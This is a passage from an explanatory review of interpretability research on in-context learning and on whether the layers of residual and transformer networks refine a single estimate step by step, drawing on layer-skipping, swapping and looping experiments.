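According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt compared two kinds of attention head in several language models. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of a pattern and copy what came next, while function-vector heads carry the task vector. In larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. Induction heads may be a precursor to function-vector heads during training.

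Task vectors and gradient descent are compatible, though, because a model could use gradient descent to compute the task vector it stores. In linear regression, the estimated weights are a vector that summarizes the examples, whichever algorithm produced them. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction doesn't keep such a vector in any token, so finding one that carries the whole task would count against that construction in particular. The rank-one identity doesn't help to choose between the accounts, since Dherin and colleagues note that the change in bias resembles a task vector.

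Tasks that the model couldn't have learned in pretraining would distinguish the accounts. A model that only selects among familiar tasks should fail on a new one however many examples it gets, like the memorizing predictor that Raventós and colleagues studied. A model that fits a predictor to the examples should keep improving as it gets more. Arbitrary rules on made-up inputs would test this better than sentiment or news topics, which surely appear often in the training text. Success on such rules would show that the model had fitted something new, and researchers could then compare its errors after each added example with those of gradient descent and competing algorithms.

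## Whether layers of trained networks refine one estimate step by step

The claim that layers perform gradient descent on the examples in a prompt applies only when there are examples, and most text has none. A weaker claim, which applies to any input, is that successive layers improve one shared estimate, such as a guess at the next token, whether or not they follow the gradient of a known loss. Researchers studying image networks proposed this a year before the transformer appeared.

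### Several layers for one set of features

Removing any layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, raises its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. This fits the textbook view that each layer computes a new and more abstract representation from the one below, so that removing a layer leaves the next one with input it cannot use. Removing a layer from a residual network reduces accuracy much less.

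Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the difference by grouping blocks into stages. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks refine the same features. A new level of abstraction begins only with the next stage. If $a_k$ is the value of a feature after block $k$ and $A$ is the value it is approaching, the hypothesis requires

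$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0,$$

where the average runs over inputs. Subtracting this condition for neighbouring blocks gives $\mathbb{E}[a_k - a_{k-1}] = 0$, so each block's corrections must average to zero.

Greff and colleagues checked the condition on a 50-layer network with 5,000 photographs. The error averaged close to zero in three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block.

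The shrinking spread is weak evidence because nobody knows $A$ independently of the network, so the error can only be measured against the stage's final value. A random walk would show the same pattern. If each of four blocks adds an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, the difference from the final value averages zero after every block, and its standard deviation falls from 1.73 after the first block to 1.41, 1 and 0 after the next three.

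### Why a useful block points against the gradient

Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced the unknown target with the loss. Applying their first-order formula to every block from $i$ onwards gives

$$L(h_N) \approx L(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{N-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial L(h_j)}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_N$ is the final state and $L(h_j)$ is the loss if the final classifier read $h_j$ directly. Training lowers the left side, so it pushes the sum down and favours outputs that point against the gradient.

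The sum can be negative even if some of its terms are positive, so training doesn't have to make every block move in a direction that lowers the loss. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply the negative cosines that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured in every block.

They also found that, in two of their four architectures, dropping the first block ruined the network's accuracy, while dropping most later blocks barely affected it. They concluded that the early blocks build new representations and the later ones refine them. These refinements mainly helped with borderline pictures, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer.

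*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. The cosine between random vectors of the same dimension would fall below −0.0006 only 5% of the time, so the alignment is far from chance. But even at a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient.

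Even a network that refined its estimate perfectly would score well short of −1, because its layers have no access to the next token. A fairer test would average the gradient over possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own final probabilities.

A more basic problem is that almost any useful block should show negative alignment, whether it refines a guess or looks up a fact. If a useful block's output is scaled up gradually from zero to full strength, with the later layers unchanged, the loss ends lower than it started. The initial slope of the loss is the inner product of the block's output with the gradient, so this inner product is negative unless the loss rises before it falls.

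### Skipping and swapping layers

If neighbouring layers refine the same estimate, a network should tolerate losing or reordering some of them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping usually did less harm than deleting. Removing or moving the first layer, however, was catastrophic.

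In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to Llama 2. Performance declined gradually when they ran the middle layers in reverse or random order. It also declined gradually when they ran these layers in parallel on the same input and averaged the outputs, except on mathematical word problems.

Gradient descent could explain this tolerance, since the order of its steps makes no difference on a quadratic loss. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) offers a rival explanation. A signal can pass through or bypass each block, so a network with 54 blocks contains $2^{54}$ paths, most of them fairly short. The error rises smoothly as more blocks are deleted or shuffled, as expected if the output behaves like a vote among these paths.

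*From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that looped models tolerate swapping less well than ordinary models, which is a reason to doubt that this tolerance indicates a shared update rule.

Sun and colleagues also fed the averaged output of the $M$ parallel layers back into the same layers several times. Averaging adds only $1/M$ of the layers' combined update, so it should take about $M$ passes to add as much as the layers did in sequence. The best number of passes was roughly proportional to $M$, which would be the case whether the layers take gradient steps or make unrelated small additions.

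The response of later layers to a missing layer is more informative. Suppose each layer halves an error that starts at 1, so the corrections are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Skipping the first layer then doubles the second layer's correction from 0.25 to 0.5. In an ensemble whose members contribute independently, removing one member would not change the others' contributions.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. The changes were considerable when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network and small when it was in the second, even though the second-half layers mattered for the prediction. The prediction read from the residual stream also approaches the final one in the second half. The layers that most visibly improve the prediction therefore respond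 least to each other, which looks more like each layer contributing independently than like each correcting the error left by earlier ones. But refinement in very short steps could also explain the weak response. If each layer removed only 5% of the remaining error, skipping one would increase the later corrections by only about 5%.

### Repeating layers

Sun and colleagues also replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer. This did more damage than any of their other changes, including removing the middle layers. The result rules out the simplest shared rule, in which every middle layer takes the same step with the same step size. Gradient descent with a separate step size for each layer could also fail if one layer's step were repeated. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 10, taking the step of size 1 twice would multiply the error in the steep direction by 81.

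Repeating a short block of layers once can improve a trained model's accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B a second time, without retraining, raised its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. That block was the best of many tried, so some of the gain could be luck. *From Growing to Looping* reports similar gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating four middle layers. If these models do iterate, one iteration may therefore take several layers.

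Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a 110-layer image network 20 extra times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly needed to damp their repeated regression layer. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test pictures rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such pictures, so the gain was roughly five more correct answers. The average loss on the test set went up.

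### One layer in place of six

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) directly tests whether one repeated layer can replace several in tabular foundation models. These transformers read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of further rows. They usually train on synthetic tables and learn each new task from the rows in the prompt, so they are closer to the regression transformers than language models are.

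Rezaei Balef and colleagues first examined six existing models on 49 two-class datasets. When they trained a separate readout for each layer, early layers already gave good predictions. Skipping an early layer usually hurt performance most. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped and then recovered over the following layers. This recovery would be expected if later layers correct the remaining error, but it could also come from redundant layers that do the same job. Repeating a layer helped slightly in some models, such as TabPFN(v1) and LimiX-16M. Swapping layers hurt performance more than it does in language models.

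They then trained three small models with the same type of layer on synthetic tables:

| Model | Distinct layers | Passes through each layer | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | 6 | 1 | 3.72 million | 62.3 hours |
| Looped | 1 | Up to 6 | 0.75 million | 68.8 hours |
| Single layer | 1 | 1 | 0.75 million | 11.9 hours |

The looped model had a fifth of the six-layer model's parameters but performed almost identically, while the single layer without looping was clearly worse. On these tasks, the improvement therefore came from the extra computation rather than the extra weights. However, the models were small and performed worse than the full-sized TabPFN(2.5).

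The result shows that one repeated layer is enough for the task. It doesn't show that the six-layer model learned six copies of one update, because layers that perform different operations could reach the same accuracy. Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee that every pass does the same thing. A looped layer could behave differently on each pass if the residual stream records how far the computation has gone, just as a processor can run a program with many different steps on the same circuits.

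In other settings, repeating a layer did not replace distinct layers as fully. Jastrzębski and colleagues used the same weights for most of the blocks within each stage of a 110-layer image network. This network, which normalized each pass separately, had about 570,000 parameters and a test error of 6.62%. The version without shared weights had about three times as many parameters and a test error of 6.13%.

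*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) estimated that in language models, a block repeated $r$ times is equivalent to $r^{0.46}$ distinct blocks, so four passes count as about 1.9 blocks. If repetition were as good as separate layers, the exponent would be 1. Part of the shortfall may be because distinct layers can store more facts, which would be an advantage even if every layer followed the same update rule.

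### Whether the updates share an objective

In language models, the updates of neighbouring layers often partly cancel. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. Neighbouring layers' updates had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. In the OLMo models, the pattern developed during pretraining.

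Gradient descent also produces updates that alternate in sign when its steps are slightly too long. On a quadratic loss, each update in a direction with curvature $a$ equals $1 - \eta a$ times the previous one. If $\eta a = 1.2$, each update is −0.2 times the previous one, so updates two steps apart have the same sign. Patrawala and colleagues instead suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. The cosines are consistent with both this explanation and overly long gradient steps.

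If every layer takes a gradient step on the same quadratic loss with curvature matrix $H$, the Jacobian of layer $l$'s update is $-\eta_l H$, so all layers should respond most strongly to the same directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) compares the leading directions of neighbouring layers and reports alignment close to chance, except for a peak in the middle of a trained OLMo model. This is evidence against plain gradient steps on a common quadratic loss, but it doesn't rule out a loss whose curvature changes as the state moves, or a different preconditioner in each layer.

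*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) divides the layers of eight models into three phases. Updates first spread the token states over more directions, then narrow down the candidates for the next token without adding directions, and finally concentrate the states in a form the readout can use. In deeper models, most of the extra layers fall in the middle phase, as we would expect if those layers repeated one procedure. The first and last phases barely grow, so a single update rule is more plausible for the middle layers than for the whole network.

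### What a shared update rule would predict

A pipeline of different operations can also improve the prediction at every stage. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands, and 200 capitals are equally likely at first. One layer works out the continent, which leaves 45 candidates, and the next identifies the country. The loss falls from 5.3 to 3.8 and then to 0, but the two layers perform different lookups, and repeating the first would not reduce the loss further.

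Lad and colleagues describe language models as a pipeline with four stages. Early layers combine word pieces, the next ones build features, later ones turn the features into predictions, and the last ones remove noise. In the second stage, probes recover more information from layer to layer while the prediction hardly improves, so a layer can do useful work without making the prediction much better.

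Whether the estimate improves can also depend on how it is measured. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that a state can turn towards its final direction while its distance from the final state changes little. For example, if the current state has length 1 and the final state has length 10, turning from a right angle to perfect alignment reduces the distance only from 10.05 to 9.

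A better test would feed the same hidden state into several middle layers. If the layers take plain gradient steps on one loss, their updates should be parallel and differ only in length. If each layer uses a different preconditioner, a fixed matrix should relate one layer's updates to another's, and researchers could fit that matrix on some states and test it on new ones. If the layers instead perform different operations in sequence, there is no reason to expect the fitted matrix to work on new states.

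Researchers could also feed a state from the end of the middle phase back into that phase's earlier layers. Layers acting as a nearly converged optimizer would change it only slightly, because little error would remain, whereas layers acting as a pipeline could change it a lot by repeating an unnecessary operation. A large change would be harder to interpret, since the earlier layers never received such states in training.
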